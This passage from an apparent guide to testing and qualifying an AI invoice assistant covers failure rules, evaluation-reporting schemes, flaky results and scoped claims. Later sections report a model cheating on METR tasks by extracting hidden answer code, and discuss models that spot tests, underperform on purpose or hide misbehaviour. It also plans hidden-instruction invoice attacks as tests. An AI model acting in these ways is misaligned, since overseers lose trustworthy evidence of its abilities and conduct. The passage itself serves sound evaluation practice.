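Fresh samples don't remove the problem of repeated attempts. If the company repairs and retests ten times, a bad version gets ten chances to pass. One solution is to divide the 5% risk in advance, allowing 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and half as much again for each later one. The total stays below 5% however many attempts there are. For R2 with no errors allowed, this requires 368 invoices at the first attempt, 437 at the second and 505 at the third. Each further attempt adds only about 69 invoices.

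### Rules that allow no failures

Under the UK nuclear practice that Littlewood and Wright describe, a system cannot be accepted if it fails even once in testing. The rule for R2 could instead allow one error in 473 invoices.

The nuclear rule is easy to apply and leaves little room for argument. It suits simple safety systems, which engineers are supposed to understand completely, so a failure means they have misunderstood something. But it also rejects many good systems. For a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, the test at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 demands. A system that fails once in 50,000 demands is five times better than required, but it has only a 40% chance of completing that test without a failure. If the rule allowed one failure, the test would take about 66,000 demands, and the same system would have a 62% chance of passing.

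A rule that allows no failures also rewards the wrong behaviour. Longer tests are more likely to find a failure, so a developer has a reason to keep them short. When a failure does occur, the whole project may depend on whether someone can blame the test equipment. People under this pressure are more likely to drop results, so a strict rule needs an especially good log. (As Salako and Zhao show, an occasional failure can even help a statistical argument in a long test, by ruling out the suspicion that every run was bound to succeed.)

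Someone should examine each error, even where the rule permits some, as it does for R2. If the assistant had read 1,250 euros as 125,000, the company would want to know why.

### What reporting schemes require

Several groups have proposed standard formats for reporting AI evaluations. They differ in how much they would reveal about failures.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of 28 criteria for tests of whether a language model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the context of an evaluation, such as who the auditors were, who paid them and what access they had. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary that developers can complete quickly. The similarly named *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is a website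 that collects published results automatically and marks missing information.

| Scheme | What it asks for that bears on failures | What a developer can still omit |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Number of runs, uncertainty, results under other conditions, evidence that would have changed the conclusion, disagreements about the results | Whole evaluations |
| Audit Cards | Limitations, assumptions, conflicts of interest, conditions that would make the results obsolete | Individual failed results, which have no heading of their own |
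| EvalCards | Scores, metrics and prompting methods for the evaluations reported, with a section on safety | Evaluations with poor results, because the scheme doesn't demand completeness |
| Evaluation Cards | Sources and settings of published scores, with gaps visible to readers | Any result, without a penalty |

STREAM comes closest to dealing with failure directly. It asks developers to state "falsification conditions", the results that would have changed their conclusion, and to say whether they registered these in advance. Without such conditions, a developer can explain away any result. But none of the four schemes would reveal the nine failed versions in the opening example if the vendor reported only the tenth.

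Dhar and colleagues are deliberately lenient. They criticise developers for emphasising only their strong results, but they also want small teams to use the format, and requiring complete testing would discourage those teams. This leniency is reasonable for a public summary but less suitable for a qualification record, where the company can require completeness from its own testers and, by contract, from a vendor.

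Existing reports often fall short of these standards. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against 23 STREAM criteria. At least one report fully or partly satisfied 16 of the criteria, but none satisfied the other seven, which included falsification conditions, example questions and full details of how the testers tried to get the best performance from the model.

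One of their examples shows how omitting a detail can hide a change. On a test of practical virology, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when asked to choose one correct answer, so the newer model seemed no more capable. In the test designers' harder format, which requires a model to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A finding of no increase in capability is reassuring, so readers need to know whether the test could have detected one.

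The comparison has limits. Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM, and they chose reports that were already unusually detailed. They had to use their own judgement on many criteria, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They also think reports have become more detailed over time.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine items, from 0 (no information) to 2 (full information). The average score was 0.86, and the lowest was 0.15, for the integrity of the process, such as how the developer chose and paid the auditors. The scores measure only openness, so a report that stated it had no outside review, and justified this, could get full marks for that item.

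Ghosh and colleagues have the largest collection, with about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. None of the 635 benchmarks had an entry in the field for preregistration, a plan published before the test. This may be partly because their website gathers most of its data from sources that never collected this information. The website can show which details are missing from a published score, but not whether a developer ran a test and published nothing.

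### What to record, what reviewers see and what to publish

A company can record everything, show most of it to reviewers, such as internal approvers, an outside auditor or a government institute, and publish much less. People who object to keeping failures are often thinking of publishing them.

| Item | Company's record | Reviewers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack on R3 | Full invoice, settings and log | The same, in confidence | Type of attack, its effect and whether a repair worked |
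| Test invoices for R2 | All invoices, with correct answers | A random sample | Number, sampling rule and one invented example |
| Attempts | Every run and version | Totals, and any run on request | Number of attempts, versions and failures |
| Cause of a failure | Full investigation | Findings and remaining doubts | Short explanation |

The most serious objection is that details of a failure can help attackers. An invoice that diverts payments also shows others how to commit fraud, and a failed biological safety test could reveal something more dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving dangerous details out of public reports, giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that party. The public then has to trust the third party, but no longer depends on the developer alone.

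Publishing failed cases could also leak test items, and a high score means little if developers can train a model on the questions. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one example carries much less risk than publishing a whole test, and that the developer can black out sensitive parts, such as the name of a pathogen. The number of failures reveals no test items, so the risk of leaks is no reason to withhold it. Once engineers have used a failed case to make a repair, it is no longer suitable for estimating the error rate, so keeping it secret matters less.

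Noise is mainly a problem of presentation. A company that runs automated tests every night may collect thousands of failures, many with the same cause, and a reviewer who gets them all will probably read none. The testers can group the failures by cause and report the size of each group, as long as reviewers can open the original logs and check a random sample. Ghosh and colleagues do something similar on their website, where a plain-language summary and a detailed research view draw on the same data. Some failures will turn out to be unstable or caused by the test itself. The testers should label these and keep them, because if people could delete failures with those labels, they could use the labels to hide real ones.

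A company should record failed tests even though a written record of a known fault could help someone who sues it. Restricting access doesn't necessarily keep the record out of court, so lawyers may advise engineers to write down as little as possible. But the fault will harm customers whether or not anyone records it, and without a record the company is less likely to repair it or to be able to show that it tried. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which they say obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, exposing many patients to heart risks. A company can reasonably take legal advice on how to word its findings and who may read them, but that advice shouldn't decide whether it records a failed test.

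## Flaky, inconclusive and invalid results

The company's end-to-end test of R4 passed 57 times and failed 3 times on the same invoice and system version. The testers have to find out why the verdict changed before the company can use this result.

### Where variation comes from

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how a single different token can lead an agent to call a different tool, which may change everything it does afterwards.

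Even at temperature zero, a model's output can vary, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend on the order of addition. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, each addition gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the two fours first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

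The order of addition changes because a server processes many customers' requests together in batches. Batch size depends on traffic and affects how the hardware divides up long sums. If two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies varying batch size as the main reason commercial models give varying answers at temperature zero. In one demonstration, a graphics processor repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times with identical results, but multiplying one row alone gave a different answer from multiplying the same row as part of a batch of 2,048. A company that runs its own server can use routines that always add in the same order, but a vendor's customer can't control the other customers' traffic.

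Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this kind of variation by having GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke ran the same setup five times at temperature zero. Two runs disagreed on 2.78% of the labels on average, and 65 questions (5.42%) changed label at least once in the five runs. A single rerun would have revealed about 33 of those 65 on average.

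Results on other tasks may vary much more. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature zero changed by double-digit percentages between runs. A company therefore has to measure the variation in its own system.

Much of an agent's variation comes from outside the model. The table adapts Hydari and Iqbal's list to the invoice system and adds the grader, which is whatever decides whether a run passed.

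| Source | Example | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The assistant words a register search differently | Temperature zero or a fixed random seed |
| Model server | Batch size changes with traffic | Own server with a fixed order of addition |
| Context | The search lists suppliers in a different order | Reuse the saved input |
| Control code | A time limit expires and the assistant tries again | Simulated clock |
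| Tools and network | The ledger replies late | Replay recorded replies |
| Grader | An AI judge rejects a summary it accepted before | Exact script, where possible |

### Separating the sources

Testers can separate these sources by repeating a run while holding more or fewer of them fixed:

1. Score one saved run 20 times. Any difference comes from the grader.
2. Give the model the same saved input 20 times, with recorded replies from the tools. New differences come from sampling or the model server.
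3. Repeat this at temperature zero. The differences that remain come mostly from the server.
4. Reconnect the live tools. Any additional variation probably comes from the tools, the network or the control code.

Twenty repetitions are enough to find frequent variation but not rare faults. If a fault appears in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in any of 20 runs (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The testers might then wrongly conclude that recording the tools' replies had removed the fault. They need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

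A grader can be consistently wrong, so the first step shows only that its verdicts are repeatable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is a guide for outside evaluators from ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. It recommends comparing an AI judge's verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample, running several trials of each test item, and keeping complete logs of both the tested model and the judge. The guide mainly covers automated tests of models. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network will focus particularly on agents in its later work.

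### What retries hide

Many automated test systems rerun a failed test and report a pass if any attempt succeeds. Suppose a fault makes 5% of runs fail, independently of one another. With up to three attempts, the test reports a failure only when all three fail, and the chance of that is

0.05³ = 0.000125, or one in 8,000.

A team that runs the test 20 times a day would expect one reported failure in 400 days. If the live system makes 200 payments a day under the same conditions, the fault will affect about ten of them daily. Even when a fault spoils half of all runs, the test still passes under this rule 87.5% of the time.

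The rule measures whether the system can succeed at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that it succeeds every time is pᵏ, which is much lower:

| Success rate of one attempt | At least one success in eight | Success in all eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 99.999999% | 43% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 92% |

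At least one success is the right measure for R3, because an attacker can keep trying. It is also reasonable for a programmer who generates eight solutions and can reliably pick the correct one. R4 needs success every time, because an invoice can't be paid eight times and only the best result kept.

The testers should measure the chance of eight successes directly, because calculating it from the average success rate can mislead. If half the invoices always succeed and the other half succeed 80% of the time, the average success rate is 90%. The chance that a randomly chosen invoice succeeds eight times in a row is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁸ ≈ 58%, well above the 43% in the table.

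Throwing out unstable cases can flatter a system as much as retries do. Yorke compared eight ways of setting up the same classification task and kept only the questions on which all eight agreed. The accuracy of the default setup rose from 69.6% to 79.0% although not one label had changed. Agreement also didn't guarantee correctness. For 191 questions, all eight setups gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. (Some of those human labels may be wrong, since a question can concern two topics.)

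A retry can still be useful for diagnosis, provided the log keeps every attempt and the report gives the success rate for first attempts.

### Diagnosing the three failures in R4

According to the logs of the 60 runs, the payment server timed out waiting for the ledger in all three failed runs and in none of the 57 successful ones. This is a strong clue to the cause of the failures. If the timeouts were unrelated to the failures, the chance of three timeouts falling on exactly those three runs would be one in 34,220.

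The payment server sends 7,200 euros and requests a ledger entry. The ledger saves the entry, but its confirmation arrives too late. The server treats the whole operation as failed and repeats it, sending a second 7,200 euros. The ledger discards the second entry as a duplicate. The company has now paid twice, but its ledger shows one payment.

To confirm this, the testers deliberately delay the ledger's reply in 20 runs, and all 20 end in a double payment. They also find similar delays in the live ledger's logs at the end of each month, when the accountants run large reports, so the delays are not limited to the test environment. R4 makes no exception for a slow ledger, so the three failures are valid and refute R4 for this version.

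The payment server's response to the network trouble was a defect in the system under test, though someone could easily have dismissed the failures as network trouble alone.

The engineers can fix the defect by giving each payment a unique number and having the server ask the bank whether it has already made the payment with that number before sending money again. The diagnosis also lets them make the test deterministic by forcing the delay in every run, so a useless repair would fail on the first run. If they still relied on delays that occur by chance in 5% of runs, a useless repair would have a 4.6% chance of passing another 60 runs.

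### Verdicts for requirements that tolerate some failures

Some variation is acceptable if the requirement sets a rate. Suppose the company requires the assistant's summaries for the clerk to be acceptable in at least 85% of runs. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a testing tool that calculates a 95% confidence interval for the success rate and compares it with the threshold. The test passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is inconclusive otherwise.

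If 90% of the summaries are acceptable, the verdict depends on the number of runs:

| Runs | Confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

AgentAssay can also check after each run whether to continue testing, using a method the statistician Abraham Wald developed. Suppose a success rate of 90% is good and 80% is unacceptable. The tool divides the probability of the run's outcome at 80% by its probability at 90%, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. A success adds log(0.8/0.9) ≈ −0.118 and a failure adds log(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.693. Testing stops with a pass when the total falls to −2.25, or with a fail when it rises to 2.89. These limits come from the error rates chosen beforehand, here a 5% chance of failing a good system and a 10% chance of passing a bad one.

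Twenty successes in a row are enough for a pass, and five failures in a row are enough for a fail. On average the test takes about 54 runs whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates takes about 100. (Bhardwaj gives 34 for the 80% case, but the formula in the paper gives 54.) Unlike rerunning until a pass, this method counts every run and follows a stopping rule that nobody can adjust after seeing the results.

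Bhardwaj's experiments provide less evidence about whether the tool can find faults. Sequential testing stopped after 22 runs on average, compared with 100 for the fixed test, but the agents passed every run. A system near the threshold would need more runs, and the experiment couldn't test whether the method catches a fall in the success rate. Bhardwaj also reports 86% power to detect changes in how agents behave, such as the tools they use or the amount of text they write. Nobody had planted a fault, so it isn't clear how many of the detected changes mattered.

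Bhardwaj argues that testers should accept variation as a feature of AI agents, whereas conventional software engineers try to eliminate it. That makes sense for the wording of a summary. But R4's 57 passes in 60 runs give an interval of 86.3% to 98.3%, so with an 85% threshold the tool would pass a system that sometimes pays twice. A statistical verdict is suitable only if the requirement allows failures.

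### Finding no effect

People often misreport an inconclusive result as evidence that nothing happened.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with access to language models and the others with only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the whole series, against 6.6% in the other group. This result alone doesn't show that language models don't help novices in the laboratory.

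Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. Two more successes in the first group would have reversed the order. A rough 95% interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.22 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with language models cutting the completion rate by 78% or nearly tripling it. If the models had really doubled the rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had about a 28% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would have required roughly 640 people.

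Far more people succeeded at individual tasks than at the whole series. When the researchers pooled these results, they estimated that language models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate suggests some benefit, but the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

To support a claim of no meaningful effect, researchers have to decide beforehand how large an effect would matter. If they chose a factor of 1.25 in either direction, the whole interval would have to lie between 0.8 and 1.25. The trial's interval doesn't, so that claim remains undecided. The interval does support the weaker claim that mid-2025 language models do not triple a novice's chance of success at a typical task, but it can't establish what newer models would do.

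The company could make the same mistake after a model update. Suppose the old version misread one of 100 invoices and the new version misreads two. The difference is not statistically significant, but the new version's error rate could be as high as 6.2% at 95% confidence. "We found no significant change" would be true, but it would not support R2.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

More data can't resolve every inconclusive result. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

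The model often cheated, meaning that it exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
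|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting them as failures probably understates what the model could do without cheating, since it may have cheated on tasks it could have solved. Counting them as successes would give the model credit for finding the answer key.

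METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. All three are compatible with a horizon of at least five hours, so a claim that modest would depend less on the scoring rule. METR did conclude that the model was not far beyond other leading models, but it based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI supplied. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

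Although the cheating attempts are poor evidence of the model's skill, they are good evidence of its behaviour. A company testing whether the model stays within its instructions should count each one as a failure. The same run can be invalid for one claim and valid for another, so the record needs to state which claim the run is being used to support or reject.

### Faulty tests

A test can be invalid because its answer key or scoring code is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which automated tests decide whether a model's code works. AI companies used it for years to compare their models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models had often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

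That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately audited the problems most likely to have faulty tests. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Flawed tests can lower a model's score by rejecting correct code, while exposure in training can raise it by helping the model pass problems it couldn't otherwise solve. Nobody can correct a published score for these faults without examining the individual runs.

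OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. Outside confirmation helps here because OpenAI competes on these scores. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

If a company finds a fault in its own test, it can sometimes correct the results without running the test again. Suppose the answer key for R2 lists amounts before tax. If the testers kept the assistant's outputs, they can correct the key and score all the invoices again. They have to include the invoices that passed, since some may have passed only because the assistant also gave the amount before tax. If the fault changed what the assistant received, such as by cutting off the second page of every invoice, they have to run the test again.

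Problems on the model server need more care. The Network warns that a provider may run a model in a degraded form, for example with less precise arithmetic, and recommends comparing early results with published scores. A poor result from a degraded model may be invalid as a measure of the model at its best. But if the company will buy its service from the same provider, the degraded model is part of the configured system, and the failure is a valid result.

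### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if something in its input suggests a test, such as a supplier called Test Company Ltd or a payment of exactly 1,234.56 euros. If it does, a pass is evidence only of how the model behaves on inputs that look like tests.

Recognising tests can greatly increase a model's chance of passing them. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of real cases, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of the test cases. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.2%, so it has a 55% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, which would seem to show that its failure rate is below 1%. If it never recognised a test, its chance of completing those runs without a failure would be 0.2%.

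A model might deliberately perform worse than it can on a test for a dangerous ability, and developers might then take the low score as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks that it is being tested. The Network recommends reporting such remarks, but cautions that a model may be aware of the test without saying so, and that measuring unexpressed awareness is still an open research problem. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason extensively about the evaluation environment. METR is somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. It might become more worried if future models appear to misbehave much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

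This argument can become impossible to refute, since bad behaviour counts against a model and good behaviour counts as a sign of concealment. Testing whether the cues matter is more useful. For R3, the testers could prepare 300 pairs of invoices with the same hidden instruction. One invoice in each pair would contain obvious signs of a test, and the other would closely copy real correspondence. If the assistant resists the instruction more often when the signs are present, its passes on those invoices are weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. If there is no difference, there is less reason to worry, although both groups might still contain a cue the testers overlooked.

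R1 is much less exposed to this problem because the payment server runs the same code whether or not the assistant recognises a test. This is another reason to enforce absolute limits outside the model.

### Classifying a puzzling result

When a result is hard to interpret, the testers can classify it in the following order. They keep the original verdict in the record and add each new label beside it.

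1. Save the evidence. Before anyone reruns the test, store the input, output, tool replies, scores, version numbers and database state.
2. Test the check. Score the saved run again, have a person confirm the expected answer, and see whether the test passes a known good case and fails a known bad one. If the check is faulty and the fault could have changed the verdict, the result is invalid. Repair the check, then rescore or rerun every affected case.
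3. Repeat the run. Fix the number of repetitions first and change nothing. If the verdict varies, the result is flaky, and the testers hold the possible sources fixed until they find the cause.
4. Assign the cause. If it lies in the configured system, or in conditions that the system will meet in use, the failures are valid. One is enough to refute an absolute requirement such as R4, and each counts towards the rate in a requirement such as R2. If the cause lies in the check, the result is invalid. If nobody finds the cause, the result remains flaky and can't support the claim.
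5. Compare valid results with the requirement. If the uncertainty includes both acceptable and unacceptable values, the result is inconclusive. The testers then plan a larger or better test and set its size in advance.

R4's three failures went through steps 3 and 4. The biology trial would stop at step 5, and an answer key that listed pre-tax amounts would stop at step 2.

The testers should examine passes in the same way, at least for a random sample. People tend to investigate failures more closely, which creates a bias even if every correction is right. Suppose an assistant passes 54 of 60 runs, and the testers find that three of the six failures are invalid. Removing them raises the success rate from 90% to about 95%. But if the same fault also turned three real failures into passes that nobody checked, the true rate is 51 out of 57, or 89%.

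Someone who doesn't benefit from the outcome should approve any change from "failed" to another label, because an engineer facing a launch deadline can find a reason to call almost any failure invalid.

### When to quarantine a test

When a software team quarantines a test, its failures temporarily stop blocking releases. Teams do this because an unreliable test wastes time and leads people to ignore warnings, some of which may later be real.

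The usual excuse is that the failure is "probably just a flaky test". Bhardwaj cites research in which 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects were flaky. So at least 84% of those failures were not flaky, and the R4 example shows that a flaky failure can also be a genuine defect.

Quarantining a test is justified if the testers have evidence that the test itself is at fault and another working test covers the same requirement. The quarantined test should keep running, with its results logged, and a named person should have a deadline for repairing it. Suppose a test of foreign-currency invoices gets exchange rates from a public website and fails whenever the website is down. In live use the system gets its rates from the company's bank, so these outages don't affect it. The company can quarantine the test for a week while someone replaces the website with recorded rates, as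 long as another test still checks the currency calculation.

The company could not have quarantined the R4 test before the diagnosis, because nobody knew whether the fault was in the test or the system, and no other check compared the payment, approval and ledger from end to end. A system released while the test was quarantined would have made a double payment in about one run in 20.

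## Stating the outcome with its scope and conditions

Once the testers have classified their results, the company still has to decide whether it may use the invoice assistant. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) recommends keeping three separate records. The test result contains the counts, the uncertainty and the logs. The evidence assessment gives the status of each claim, with reasons. The deployment decision states what the company may do with the system, who authorised it and for how long. R-BED is a proposed specification by one independent researcher, who says that nobody has validated it empirically.

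Srivastava gives the invented example of a customer-service agent that may issue refunds up to a limit. For a small pilot, the company decides in advance that when testers force the agent to attempt over-limit refunds, at most 10% may get through. None of the testers' 25 attempts succeeds, but the upper confidence bound is 13.7%, so the evidence doesn't yet support a claim that the rate is 10% or less. Engineers then add an authorisation check on the server. An independent team makes 60 attempts, none succeeds, and the bound falls to 6.0%, which is low enough to support the claim.

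Even so, Srivastava's rules permit only a pilot with 5% of support tickets for 30 days, and only because the server check can stop a bad refund. A full launch would require evidence from realistic use for a stricter claim, that no unauthorised refund is ever completed, and nobody has that evidence.

### Supported, refuted or unresolved

In R-BED, the status of a claim means the following:

- Supported: adequate evidence backs the claim for a stated population, system version, period and set of conditions. If the claim is about a rate, the upper confidence bound must be no higher than a threshold fixed before the test.
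- Refuted: valid evidence shows that the system violated a required condition.
- Unresolved: important evidence is missing, invalid, too imprecise or not independent enough.

(Srivastava also allows "not applicable", with a written justification.)

The type of confidence bound can change a claim's status. Srivastava writes that 29 clean trials are enough for a 10% threshold, which is correct for a one-sided bound like the one from the clean-record formula. But the refund example uses two-sided intervals, which would require 36. After 30 clean trials, the claim would be supported with a one-sided bound (9.5%) but unresolved with a two-sided interval (upper bound 11.6%). The company should choose the type of bound when it chooses the threshold.

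An unresolved claim must not count as safe. If it did, the easiest way to qualify a system would be to test it as little as possible. An agent that lets through 10% of over-limit refunds has a 59% chance of blocking five in a row, but only a 7% chance of blocking 25. An unresolved claim shouldn't count as unsafe either, because the company doesn't know whether it is. The assessment should explain why the claim is unresolved, because the reason determines what to do next. For example, if only the developers produced the results, the company may need an outside team.

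Good evidence must also be less likely to appear if the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, discuss a measure of this for evidence e and claim c:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

The value is near 0 for evidence that can't distinguish the two cases and near 1 for evidence that almost rules out the alternative. Suppose the assistant misreads either 0.1% or 1% of invoices. No errors on 40 invoices scores 0.18, because that result is probable at either error rate, while no errors on 299 scores 0.87. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements to exact values, and the question is useful without the arithmetic.

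### Writing the scope

The claim "The assistant reads invoices with 99% accuracy" has no scope. A scoped claim covers the five fields of the record used earlier to compare studies: object, population, conditions, outcome and period. For R2, it might be "Version 3.1 of the assistant extracts the wrong amount from at most 1% of the euro invoices emailed over the next six months by the 400 suppliers in the register, if the mix of PDFs and paper scans stays about the same."

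The company should also list what the claim leaves out, such as new suppliers, other currencies and due dates. Hsu and colleagues do this for a hypothetical bank agent that reviews alerts about possible financial crime. The claim covers two patterns, rapid movement of funds and structuring, which means splitting transactions to avoid reporting rules. It excludes terrorist financing, sanctions evasion and several other patterns, as well as other countries. They also list actions the agent may never take, such as closing a case or freezing an account. The out-of-scope statement is longer than the claim, which seems sensible because people are likely to assume that a system for financial-crime alerts handles every such alert.

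Imprecise wording can also hide failed attempts. Bloomfield and Rushby would replace "passed N tests" with a claim that the system handled N successive demands without failure and that no other failures occurred.

### Two scores for one model

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like puzzles that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the puzzles. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. Testing cost $26,000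 with the Standard harness and $19,000 with the Provider Adapter.

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives the 99.9% in its opening summary without naming the harness. Many outlets then compared it with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a second score for Sol, from a test that OpenAI ran with settings similar to the Provider Adapter's:

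| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning retained, conversation compacted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% (ARC Prize's test) |

Astra leads by 55 points in one column and 62 in the other, but comparing scores across the columns gives a lead of 92. The effect of the settings on Sol is also hard to state without a baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a tripling, but a rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, so OpenAI presumably started from a different score.

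Neither of Astra's scores is wrong. The Standard harness score is better for comparing companies' models under common conditions, but a customer who uses OpenAI's settings may learn more from the other score. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts different general-purpose settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder.

### A law firm's audit

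Reynolds gives a hypothetical example in which one set of tests leads to all three statuses. An employment-law group in Ontario wants an AI application to draft research memos for two kinds of request: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice a dismissed employee should reasonably get. Lawyers would then review the memos line by line.

The group freezes the application's configuration and selects 200 requests of each kind, one per client file, from a later period than the files used in development. Before seeing any output, two lawyers independently list the authorities that each memo must cite. The application drafts each memo twice, once normally and once after the testers insert similar but irrelevant cases near the top of its search results. Different lawyers review the two drafts. A memo is defective if a citation doesn't lead to a real source, a cited passage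 doesn't support the claim it's cited for, or a required authority is missing.

The group decides in advance to treat a claim as supported if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the defect rate after review is below 3% and no unresolvable citation remains. The claim is defeated (Reynolds's word for refuted) if the lower bound is above 3% or such a citation remains. Otherwise, the claim is unresolved.

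| Claim tested | Defective memos after review | Bound | Unresolvable citations | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clauses, normal search | 1 of 200 | Upper 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clauses, irrelevant cases added | 2 of 200 | Upper 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, normal search | 18 of 200 | Lower 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 24 of 200 | Lower 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |
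| Any later version | Not tested | – | – | Unresolved |

The first two rows differ by only one defective memo, but the rule needs a cutoff, and the unresolved status means the group needs more data on misleading search results. Pooling the two termination-clause rows wouldn't provide it. Three defects in 400 memos would give an upper bound of about 1.9%, but for a mixture of normal and altered searches, and the claim concerns only the altered ones.

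The group also can't support the reasonable-notice claim by limiting it to the requests that went well. In the normal search, 182 of the 200 memos had no defect. Limiting the claim to requests like those 182 would give a perfect record and an apparent upper bound of 1.6% on the defect rate. But because the group would be choosing cases by their outcome, any system with 182 successes would get the same result, however many failures it had.

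Subtler narrowing has the same problem. Suppose the true defect rate is 9% for every kind of reasonable-notice request, and the group sorts its 200 requests into ten categories of 20, such as by industry. Each category has a 15% chance of containing no defects, so the chance that at least one contains none is 81%. The group can treat a defect-free category as an idea to test on new files. It can also fall back on a narrower policy that it specified before the test, such as using the application only to suggest searches for these requests.

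The group can't decide whether to use the application from the supported claim alone. Reynolds would still have the group compare the alternatives, including using no assistant, on lawyers' time, confidentiality and the consequences of errors. The group also has to justify the 3% limit, because it chose that limit itself.

### Assumptions, objections and safeguards

Many claims hold only if something else is true. For example, the proof of R1 assumes that all amounts are in euros. Bloomfield and Rushby put such an assumption in a side claim next to the step that relies on it, and the side claim needs its own evidence. If the engineers don't yet know what is missing, they can add an unsupported side claim as a reminder that the step is incomplete.

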